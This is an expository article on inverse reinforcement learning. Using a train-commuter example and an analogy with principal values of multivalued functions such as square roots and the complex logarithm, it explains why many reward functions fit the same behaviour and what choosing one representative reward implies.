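# Inferring one reward function from behaviour when many fit: is it safe to pick a representative?

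## Rewards, behaviour and the problem of working backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person, animal or machine is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which is a rule for scoring what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Economists have studied a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since at least the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that both lead to much the same equations.

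Behaviour seldom identifies a single reward function. A man who cycles to work may want the exercise or may hate the bus, and his cycling looks the same either way. Methods for inferring rewards nevertheless usually return just one reward function, which people then use to plan, predict or train a machine. Whether this is safe depends on how rewards and behaviour are related.

### A commute as a decision process

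The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a series of choices in a world partly governed by chance. For example, a commuter at her home station can take a direct train to her office, which takes 50 minutes, or ride 20 minutes to an interchange and change trains. The rest of the trip takes 20 minutes if she catches the connection, which happens four times in five, and 60 if she misses it. Two equally fast lines run from the interchange to the office.

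A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. The commute has four: at home, at the interchange in time, at the interchange too late, and at the office, where the process ends. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each next state from a given state and action. For example, changing trains leads to "in time" with probability 0.8 and to "too late" with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

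The *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each state, or to each state and action; some authors also let it depend on the state that follows. Suppose the commuter cares only about time, and every ten minutes costs her one unit:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Direct train | −5 | Office |
| Home | Train to interchange | −2 | In time (0.8) or too late (0.2) |
| Interchange, in time | Either onward line | −2 | Office |
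| Interchange, too late | Either onward line | −6 | Office |

A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The *return* is the discounted total along one run of the process:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a trip with a caught connection has a return of $-2 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -3.8$, and a trip with a missed one has a return of −7.4.

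A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the formal stand-in for behaviour. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards for an agent that follows $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the versions that belong to the best possible policy, and these satisfy a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

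$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

For the commuter, changing trains has $Q^* = -2 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times (-6)) = -4.52$, and the direct train has $Q^* = -5$. The value of being at home is the higher of the two, −4.52. The *advantage* $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. It is 0 for changing trains and −0.48, or roughly five minutes, for the direct train.

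### Three models of how rewards produce behaviour

To infer the commuter's wishes from her habits, an observer has to assume something about how her wishes produce her habits. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, notes that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options and information the traveller had and to how the world responds to her actions. The assumed map from a reward function to a policy is called the *behavioural model*. Most algorithms use one of three such models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), though real people fit none of them exactly.

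Under *exact optimality*, the agent takes only actions with no shortfall:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ A^*(s,a) = 0.$$

The commuter then changes trains every day. The model is brittle for inference because one morning on the direct train would rule out the time-saving reward.

*Boltzmann rationality* allows for slips. The agent's choice probabilities are a softmax of the optimal advantages, meaning that one exponentiates the scores and then divides by their sum so that they add up to one:

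$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A^*(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta > 0$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. She almost always does when $\beta$ is large, and she picks almost at random when it is near zero. With $\beta = 1$ the commuter changes trains on 62% of mornings. Many papers write the formula with $Q^*$ in place of $A^*$, which gives the same probabilities because $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action in a state and cancels. Later authors usually credit the model to Ramachandran and Amir, who used it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

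*Maximum causal entropy* changes what the agent is trying to maximise. Entropy, $H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how random the choice in a state is: zero if the agent always does the same thing, and highest if every action is equally likely. The agent maximises the average of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t)) \right),$$

which is the return plus a bonus for randomising, with weight $\alpha > 0$. The resulting policy is again a softmax, but over the *soft Q-function*:

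$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha)},$$

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha)\right].$$

This recursion differs from the Bellman recursion above only in replacing the maximum with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The new expression is never smaller than the maximum, and the gap is largest when several actions are almost equally good. At the interchange two lines tie exactly, which adds $\alpha \log 2$, or about 0.69 when $\alpha = 1$. Discounted by one step, this raises the soft Q-value of changing trains from −4.52 to about −3.90. The direct train stays at −5 because it leaves no further choices. The commuter now changes trains on 75% of mornings.

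The same reward therefore gives 100%, 62% or 75%, depending on the model. The two noisy models differ in how the agent plans ahead. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses its current action noisily but plans as though it will act perfectly from the next step on. A maximum-entropy agent takes its own later randomness into account and favours states where acting randomly loses little reward. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) draw this contrast explicitly in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the soft maximum becomes a hard maximum and the agent becomes exactly optimal.

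Skalse and Abate justify the entropy bonus by pointing to people's limited abilities, since people tend to avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. They also use the example of a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster journey with changes, and suggest that the bonus roughly captures the appeal of the direct train. In the commute above, the bonus instead favours the interchange, because either onward line will do. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more practical reason: with the bonus, an imperfect demonstration can be modelled as a random mistake instead of an impossibility. Economists reach the same formula without assuming that people value randomness. In their version, the commuter makes the best choice for her every morning, but that choice depends on things the observer cannot see, such as a heavy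 bag, so it looks random to the observer. Rawat and Rust prefer this reading, and doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake.

### Why infer a reward at all

Imitation learning gets a machine to do what an expert does by copying the expert's policy. Stuart Russell, who posed the inverse problem in 1998, argued for learning the reward instead because it carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does, as Arora and Doshi (2018) report in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it, but the reward still applies and the agent can use it to make a new plan. Under a new timetable, for example, the commuter's policy of changing at the interchange may no longer work well, but the goal of saving time still applies and can be used to choose a new route.

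Andrew Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and building agents that behave well in a given domain. For the second, they argued that a reward often describes behaviour far more concisely than a policy does. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* quotes their summary that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

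Later applications rely on both properties. Arora and Doshi describe researchers who inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust report that a team working with Google Maps data fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust's example from economics depends entirely on transfer. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so researchers could not learn the effect of a lower tax directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how they would behave under taxes that nobody had tried.

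Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a psychologist studying what motivates a mouse and a marketer who hopes to learn what visitors to a website would value. Skalse and Abate note that when the goal is only to imitate behaviour, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, provided that it helps with the imitation.

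### Many rewards, one policy

A behavioural model is a function. Write it as

$$f : \mathcal{R} \to \Pi,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all reward functions and $\Pi$ the set of all policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this notation to describe what a learning algorithm can achieve at best. There is a true reward $R^*$, and the algorithm observes $f(R^*)$. With unlimited data it settles on some reward $\hat{R}$ for which $f(\hat{R}) = f(R^*)$. Nothing in this description makes $\hat{R}$ equal to $R^*$.

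Exact optimality fits the notation a little awkwardly. The two noisy models yield exactly one policy for each reward, but an optimal commuter could split her trips between the two onward lines in any proportion. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) discusses two solutions. The first is to fix a rule for choosing among the optimal policies. The second is to let $f$ return the whole set, which requires assuming that the observer sees every optimal policy and not just the one the agent follows.

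The commute shows how little behaviour may reveal about the reward behind it. Suppose a second commuter does not mind how long the trip takes but finds the direct train unpleasant. Her reward is −0.48 for boarding it and 0 for everything else. Changing trains is again the best choice, and the direct train again has an advantage of −0.48. At the interchange she too is indifferent between the two lines. Under each of the three models her policy is the same as the first commuter's, including the 62% and the 75%. An observer could not tell the two women apart on this timetable, however long the observation lasted.

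Ng and Russell recognised this problem, which they called degeneracy, and responded with heuristics for choosing one reward among those that fit. Amin and Singh describe much of the later work similarly, as a search for rules for picking one reward from the consistent set. One can read the chosen reward as a claim about what the commuter wants, but the behaviour alone gives no grounds for preferring that claim to its rivals. It could also be a stand-in, good enough if acting on it turns out as well as acting on the true reward would have. This second reading assumes less, and it can be tested against a particular use.

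Acting on an inferred reward is *safe*, in the sense used from here on, if it leads to low *regret* under the true reward in the intended use. Regret is the return lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one:

$$\text{regret}(\hat{\pi}) = J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat{\pi}).$$

Here $J^*$ is the average return measured by the true reward in the environment where the policy will run, $\pi^*$ is the best policy there, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy computed from the inferred reward. How much regret counts as low depends on the stakes. A regret of six minutes on a train is tolerable, but an error of similar size in a drug dose might not be.

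Arora and Doshi judge an inferred reward function by how much value is lost, measured by the true reward, when acting on it. They argue that comparing the two reward functions number by number is misleading, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour, while differences in only a few places can change it greatly. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also misleading, since a single wrong move in a crucial state may ruin the task. Some direct comparisons of rewards do track the loss in value. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions that bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small loss.

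On the present timetable, an adviser who mistook the time-saver for the woman who dislikes the direct train would still send her through the interchange, with zero regret. Now suppose the railway changes the schedule so that passengers catch the connection only half the time. For someone who wants to save time, changing trains is now worth $-2 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times (-6)) = -5.6$, so the direct train, at −5, is better. The adviser would still recommend the interchange, with a regret of 0.6. An adviser who made the opposite mistake, taking the second woman for a time-saver, would put her on the direct train, with a regret of 0.48.

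These calculations are possible only because the example fixes the true reward in advance, as a researcher can in a controlled test. An adviser who has only the commuter's past trips cannot compute the regret. To call the advice safe, he would have to show that the regret is small for every reward that $f$ maps to her policy, or find some other reason to rule out the rewards for which it is large.

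## Multivalued inverses and principal branches

The adviser cannot recover the commuter's wishes from her trips because $f$ maps many rewards to the same policy. Squaring is also many-to-one, since 3 and −3 both square to 9, and a calculator returns only 3 as the square root of 9. Roots, angles and logarithms are useful models for the reward problem because we can list the discarded answers and see what goes wrong without them.

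### Fibres and selections

A function $f$ from a set $X$ to a set $Y$ is *injective* if different inputs always have different outputs. Doubling a number is injective and squaring it is not. The *fibre* of an output $y$ is the set of all inputs that $f$ sends to it:

$$f^{-1}(y) = \{x \in X : f(x) = y\}.$$

The fibre of 9 under squaring is $\{-3, 3\}$. The *multivalued inverse* of $f$ maps each output to its whole fibre. This keeps every possible input, but most calculations need a single number rather than a set.

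A *selection*, or right inverse, is a function $s$ that assigns to each output one member of its fibre. *Continuous selections of multivalued mappings* (Repovš and Semenov, 2014) uses a broader definition that also lets a selection keep several members. The non-negative square root is a selection for squaring. So are the negative root and a contrived rule that returns the positive root for whole numbers and the negative root for everything else.

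Every selection has the same lopsided relation to the original function:

$$f(s(y)) = y \ \text{ always}, \qquad s(f(x)) = x \ \text{ only if } s \text{ happens to pick } x.$$

Squaring $\sqrt{9}$ gives 9, but squaring −3 and then taking the root gives 3. No choice of the selection $s$ avoids this problem, because if two inputs have the same output, $s$ returns the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

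In the reward problem, $x$ is the true reward $R^*$, $y$ is the observed policy and $s(y)$ is the inferred reward. We can check an inferred reward by computing the policy it produces and comparing that with what the person did. Every selection passes this check because $f(s(y)) = y$, so passing is no evidence that the inferred reward is the true one. The check can only reveal errors in the calculation or the data.

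### The choice is a convention

When one selection becomes standard, its output is the *principal value*. The sine function is a good example. It gives the height of a point on a circle of radius 1, and the angles $\pi/6$ (30 degrees) and $5\pi/6$ (150 degrees) both give a height of 1/2. So do these angles plus any number of full turns. By convention, the inverse function arcsin returns the angle between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, so

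$$\arcsin(\sin(5\pi/6)) = \arcsin(1/2) = \pi/6.$$

Corless, Jeffrey and colleagues (2000), in *Reasoning about the elementary functions of complex analysis*, studied how computer algebra systems mishandle such functions. Their formula for $\arcsin(\sin z)$ has two cases, depending on the sign of the cosine, which is positive on the right half of the circle and negative on the left. Someone who knew that the cosine was negative could correct $\pi/6$ to $5\pi/6$, up to full turns. But the sine does not determine the sign of the cosine, so that sign has to be measured separately.

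The same thing happens with an equation that has too many unknowns. Suppose the only information about two numbers is that

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2.$$

The solutions form a line, $(1+t,\ 1-t)$, with one solution for every real number $t$. A common rule is to take the solution with the smallest *norm*, or length, where the squared length is

$$(1+t)^2 + (1-t)^2 = 2 + 2t^2.$$

This is smallest at $t = 0$, so the rule returns $(1, 1)$, even if the true numbers were $(5, -3)$. For linear equations in general, the *pseudo-inverse* is the matrix that computes the minimum-norm solution. It is a good selection because its answer always satisfies the equations. But nothing in the equations favours short solutions, and which solution is shortest depends on a choice of scale. If errors in the second number counted three times as much, we would minimise $x_1^2 + 3x_2^2$ and get $(1.5,\ 0.5)$.

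*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) applies this rule to rewards. It groups together rewards that differ only by *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one, where a potential is any function that assigns a number to each state. Jenner and colleagues pick one reward from each group and show that it has the smallest norm. They compare this to gauge fixing in physics, where a convention settles a quantity that the observable facts leave open. The norm requires a weight for every transition between states, and they insist on making these weights explicit. In a continuous space no choice of weights is neutral, because weights that are uniform in one description of the space are uneven in another. *STARC* proves a similar result for somewhat larger groups of equivalent rewards, each of which has exactly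 one member with the smallest norm under any given weighted norm of this type. The rule is therefore well defined once someone has chosen the weights. Both papers use the chosen reward as a standard form for comparing reward functions, so it need not be what anyone actually wants.

### Rules that hold for the whole set but not for the chosen value

Choosing one value can also break rules of calculation, as the logarithm of a complex number shows. A complex number is a point in the plane, and one can describe it by its distance $r$ from zero and its angle $\theta$, written $z = re^{i\theta}$, where $i^2 = -1$. A logarithm of $z$ is any number $w$ for which $e^w = z$. Since $e^{2\pi i} = 1$, adding $2\pi i$ to a logarithm gives another one, and the full set is

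$$\operatorname{Ln} z = \{\ln r + i(\theta + 2\pi k) : k \text{ an integer}\}.$$

The usual principal value of the logarithm, written $\operatorname{Log} z$ here, is the one whose angle lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, according to *§4.2 Definitions* in the DLMF, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's online reference on mathematical functions.

At school one learns that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With principal values this gives

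$$\operatorname{Log}(-1) + \operatorname{Log}(-1) = \pi i + \pi i = 2\pi i, \quad\text{but}\quad \operatorname{Log}((-1)(-1)) = \operatorname{Log} 1 = 0.$$

The rule holds for the full sets if we read it as DLMF's *§4.8 Identities* does, to mean that every value on one side also occurs on the other. The logarithms of −1 are the odd multiples of $\pi i$. Adding any two gives an even multiple, and the even multiples are the logarithms of 1. For principal values, the rule is safe only if the two angles add up to between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but here they add up to $2\pi$.

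Corless and colleagues trace an old classroom fallacy, $1 = \sqrt{1} = \sqrt{(-1)^2} = -1$, to the same cause. Their remedy is to carry a correction term, which they call the unwinding number. It is an integer $K$ that counts the full turns lost in returning to the principal value:

$$\operatorname{Log}(z_1 z_2) = \operatorname{Log} z_1 + \operatorname{Log} z_2 - 2\pi i K.$$

In the example $K = 1$, which brings $2\pi i$ back to 0.

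One could instead keep the full sets throughout, but Corless and colleagues object that this tends to produce very large and confusing formulas and can lose track of which unknowns are the same. For example, the set $\operatorname{Ln}(-1) + \operatorname{Ln}(-1)$ contains 0, because one may add $\pi i$ to $-\pi i$, but doubling any single logarithm of −1 gives $\pm 2\pi i$, $\pm 6\pi i$ and so on, never 0. Similarly, if the commuter has one stable reward, an analyst who kept every candidate for it would have to use the same candidate to explain her behaviour on Monday and on Tuesday.

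### Jumps

The principal logarithm also changes abruptly between neighbouring points. It is about $3.1406i$ at $-1 + 0.001i$, just above −1, and about $-3.1406i$ at $-1 - 0.001i$, just below it. The logarithms are more than 6 apart although the points are only 0.002 apart, so a measurement error too small to notice could move the answer from one value to the other.

A *branch* is a continuous selection on some connected region, and a *branch cut* is a line that one removes from the plane, or along which one accepts a jump, so that a branch exists on the rest. The principal branch of the logarithm has its cut along the negative real axis, but the cut can lie elsewhere. Corless and colleagues report that one of them learned a version in which angles run from 0 to $2\pi$. This removes the jump at −1 but creates one at 1, where points just above the axis have logarithms near 0 and points just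 below it have logarithms near $2\pi i$. They call the placement of the cut "merely" a notational convention, though an important one, and compare it to the start of the day, which astronomers placed at noon until 1925. Designers of programming languages face the same choice. *Principal Values and Branch Cuts*, part of the ANSI Common Lisp standard, requires a principal value for each multivalued function and notes that in general no choice makes the results continuous.

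No selection of the logarithm is continuous on the whole plane without zero. Suppose a selection has the value 0 at 1, and we follow it anticlockwise around the circle of radius 1. To avoid a jump, it must grow with the angle, reaching $\pi i/2$ at $i$, $\pi i$ at −1, $3\pi i/2$ at $-i$ and $2\pi i$ back at 1. But a function has only one value at 1, so the selection must jump somewhere on the circle. Starting from a different logarithm of 1 shifts every value by the same amount, so there is still a jump.

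### How far the analogy extends to rewards

The *principal reward*, by analogy, is the single reward that a selection rule returns from a fibre of the behavioural model. Like a principal root, it reproduces the observed output and may differ from the input that produced it. Reward fibres have a different shape from the fibres of squaring or the exponential, though. There is nothing between 3 and −3 that also squares to 9. Between the commuter who wants to save time and the one who dislikes the direct train there is an unbroken range of people who behave identically. Averaging their two rewards gives −2.74 for the direct train, −1 for the train to the interchange, −1 for the onward trip after a caught connection and −3 after a missed one. Changing trains is then worth

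$$-1 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (-3)) = -2.26,$$

and the direct train again falls short by 0.48. Any other weighted average gives the same shortfall. Under maximum entropy this is a general fact. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy, in which one can freely choose a number for every state at every time step. For exactly optimal agents, *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024), which works with costs instead of rewards, proves that the consistent costs form a closed convex cone: averages of members, and positive multiples of them, are also members.

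Convexity matters because of a theorem by Ernest Michael, which Repovš and Semenov describe as by far the most cited result on continuous selections. In a setting that includes the examples here, the theorem guarantees a continuous selection if each set is non-empty, closed and convex, and if the sets vary without suddenly losing members (*lower semicontinuity*). The logarithm meets every condition except convexity, since $\pi i$ and $-\pi i$ are both logarithms of −1 but their midpoint, 0, is not.

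*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that, for maximum-entropy agents, the logarithm of the policy is a reward that fits the policy. With $\alpha = 1$, the commuter who changes trains on 75% of mornings gets a reward of $\ln 0.75 \approx -0.29$ for changing, $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$ for the direct train and $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for either onward line. This selection is continuous, so it avoids the jump in the principal branch of the complex logarithm. A small change in the policy changes the reward only slightly, as long as no probability gets close to zero, where the logarithm falls steeply. But a continuous rule can still pick the wrong reward, as the minimum-norm rule did when it returned $(1, 1)$ for $(5, -3)$.

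The log-policy rule also fails in much the same way as the product rule for logarithms. Under the revised timetable, the time-saving commuter has an even chance of catching the connection, and maximum entropy now has her changing trains on about 51% of mornings. Applied to this policy, the rule gives a reward of about −0.71 for the direct train, half the earlier penalty. An analyst might conclude that she now minds the direct train less, although only the timetable has changed. Her true reward is in the fibre for each timetable, but the rule selects a different reward from each fibre.

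Jumps can also return when researchers restrict the form of the reward. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) prove that if the expert is exactly optimal and rewards are bounded but otherwise unrestricted, small errors in the transition probabilities change the set of consistent rewards only slightly. The guarantee fails under several common restrictions, including requiring reward to depend only on the state. In their example, an expert chooses an action that leads to one state slightly more often than to another, which suggests that she prefers the first state. If the observer's estimate of the probability of reaching the first state falls slightly below a half, the same choice suggests the opposite preference. Any rule that always returned a preference of some fixed strength would have to jump at a half, much as the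 logarithm jumps at its cut. For an exactly optimal expert, the set of consistent rewards also depends on which actions she ever takes, but not on how often she takes them.

Rewards also lack an accepted convention like the one that leads everyone to read $\sqrt{9}$ as 3. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two ways of fixing the reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that existing methods reach a unique reward only by adding restrictions, often implicitly. It also warns that a rule built around a reference action may be a poor fit when no action is the natural reference. In the commute, for example, two choices of reference fit the second commuter's behaviour equally well. If changing trains is set to zero, the direct train gets −0.48 and one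 could say that she dislikes the direct train. If the direct train is set to zero instead, changing trains gets +0.48 and one could say that she enjoys changing.

The analogy with squaring is weaker still under exact optimality, because $f$ can then give several outputs for one input. The guarantee $f(s(y)) = y$ is replaced by a weaker one, that the observed policy is *among* the optimal ones for the inferred reward. This can be of very little use. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with whatever an optimal agent does. It also has the smallest possible norm, so the minimum-norm rule, applied to the whole set, would return it every time. A planner using that reward could as easily choose the direct train as the interchange.

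Perhaps the most important difference in practice is whether one can undo the choice. Anyone who knows that 3 is a principal square root can supply −3, and anyone who has one logarithm can add multiples of $2\pi i$ to get the rest. DLMF states which convention applies when the text does not specify one. But a reward function in use may be only a table of numbers or a trained network. To recover the alternatives to "−0.48 for the direct train, 0 for everything else", an engineer would need the old timetable, the discount factor and the behavioural model behind the inference. Without them, the engineer could not tell from the numbers that the commuter might simply be in a hurry.

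## The rewards that fit a given behaviour

An engineer who knew the assumptions behind an inferred reward could work out every alternative to it. The inferred reward and its alternatives form the *feasible set*, which contains all the reward functions consistent with the observations under the assumed behavioural model. If the observer knows the whole policy, the feasible set is the fibre of $f$ over that policy. Some researchers try to estimate this set instead of a single reward. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), for example, proposes two algorithms that do so from a fixed batch of demonstrations.

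A short walk gives a simple case. A man is walking to a goal that is worth 10 to him, and each step costs him 1. Path A takes two steps. Path B takes three and crosses a flowerbed, which costs him a further $w$. The observer does not know $w$, which is large if he hates trampling flowers and negative if he enjoys it. Without discounting, the returns are

$$G_A = 10 - 2 = 8, \qquad G_B = 10 - 3 - w = 7 - w.$$

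The man takes path A. If he is exactly optimal, then $8 \geq 7 - w$, so $w \geq -1$. This rules out only a man who enjoys the flowerbed more than he dislikes taking one step. A man who never notices flowers ($w = 0$) and one who would go far out of his way to spare them ($w = 50$) both take path A.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

The same reasoning works for any Markov decision process. Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observed policy $\pi$ always takes the same action in a given state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let $P_a$ be the same matrix for an agent who takes action $a$ everywhere. The value of following $\pi$ is the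 present reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

$$V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \quad\text{which gives}\quad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to $\pi$. The present reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the expected value of the next state matters:

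$$P_\pi V^\pi \geq P_a V^\pi \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

in every state. Substituting the formula for $V^\pi$ gives

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

The observer knows everything in this expression except $R$, so the feasible set consists of the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and action. Amin and Singh also put upper and lower limits on the reward, which makes the set a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

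If the reward also depends on the action, the present reward no longer cancels, but the inequalities are still linear. For a commuter who always changes trains, and who gets the same reward from either onward line, only one inequality remains:

$$R(\text{change}) + 0.9\,\big(0.8\,R(\text{in time}) + 0.2\,R(\text{too late})\big) \geq R(\text{direct}).$$

The time-saver satisfies it with $-4.52 \geq -5$, and the woman who dislikes the direct train satisfies it with $0 \geq -0.48$.

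The all-zero reward turns every inequality into $0 \geq 0$, so it always belongs to the feasible set. Amin and Singh point out that observing the agent in more environments never rules this reward out. An algorithm also can't always recognise an indifferent agent, because that agent may act just like one with real goals, and answering "indifferent" would then be wrong for the second agent. Amin and Singh therefore count an algorithm as successful if it identifies every agent who is not indifferent.

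Excluding the zero reward still leaves some unhelpful candidates. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention rewards that are positive for the agent's observed actions and zero for all others. If the positive value is the same in every state, the observed policy is the only optimal one. For the commuter, such a reward would mean that she changes trains because she likes doing whatever she does, which doesn't help explain her choice.

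### Weak and strong consistency

Ng and Russell's inequalities require only that the observed policy be among the optimal ones. A reward that meets this condition is *weakly consistent*. A reward is *strongly consistent* if it has exactly the same set of optimal policies as the true reward. The zero reward is weakly consistent with any behaviour, but it is strongly consistent only if the agent is indifferent among all policies.

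For the walker, the two conditions differ only at $w = -1$, where the paths tie. If path A is his only optimal choice, the strongly consistent values are $w > -1$. If both paths are optimal for him, the only strongly consistent value is $w = -1$. A walker who sometimes took one path and sometimes the other would therefore reveal $w$ exactly, because an exactly optimal agent alternates only between equally good options.

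An observer who has seen only path A cannot tell whether there is a tie, because a man with $w = -1$ might always take path A out of habit. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can recover the full set of optimal policies if the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time. They also prove that under any other rule for breaking ties, some rewards with different sets of optimal policies produce the same behaviour.

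For a demonstrator who does take every optimal action, Skalse and colleagues describe the strongly consistent rewards exactly. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, to serve as its optimal value. Then choose rewards for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\right] \;\begin{cases} = \Psi(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is optimal in } s,\\ < \Psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

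The reward for each optimal action must make that action worth exactly $\Psi(s)$, and every other action can be worth less by any amount. The commute has six rewards, one for each of two actions in each of three states. If the commuter always changes trains and uses both onward lines, we can choose four numbers freely: $\Psi(s)$ for each of the three states, and the shortfall of the direct train, which could be 0.48 or 48.

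### What noise reveals

A noisy agent reveals the size of such shortfalls through the frequency of its mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality, a commuter who changes trains on 62% of mornings, with $\beta = 1$, must have a shortfall of 0.48 for the direct train. More generally, the policy determines every advantage $A^*(s,a)$, and the definition of the Q-function then gives

$$R(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

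The policy does not constrain $V$. Whatever values we choose for $V$, the best action in each state has zero advantage, so $V$ satisfies the Bellman recursion for the resulting reward.

Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for maximum causal entropy. The soft value of a state is $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$, so one can write the policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

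Taking logarithms and replacing $Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ with $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ gives

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

(Cao and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the entropy weight $\alpha$.) So every reward that fits the policy has this form, with $V$ as its soft value.

Conversely, any choice of $V$ gives a reward that fits. Let $R$ be the reward given by the formula with arbitrary numbers $v(s)$ in place of $V$, and let the gap $g(s)$ be the true soft value under $R$ minus $v(s)$. Cao and colleagues show that the largest gap is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the largest gap cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest gap cannot be negative, so every gap is zero. The chosen numbers are therefore the true soft values, and $R$ produces the observed policy.

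For the commuter who changes trains on 75% of mornings, with $\alpha = 1$, setting $V$ to −3.61 at home, −1.31 on reaching the interchange in time and −5.31 on reaching it too late gives the time-saver's reward. The direct train's reward is then $\ln 0.25 - 3.61 \approx -5$. Setting $V$ to 0.91, 0.69 and 0.69 in the same three states gives the reward of the woman who dislikes the direct train, and the direct train's reward becomes $\ln 0.25 + 0.91 \approx -0.48$.

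With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $n$ of the reward numbers free, one for each state. Leaving out the office, whose value is fixed at zero, the commute has six rewards and three independent probabilities, so three numbers are free. Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the Q-function, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows. A commuter's choice shows how much she likes the total but not how much of it comes from each part.

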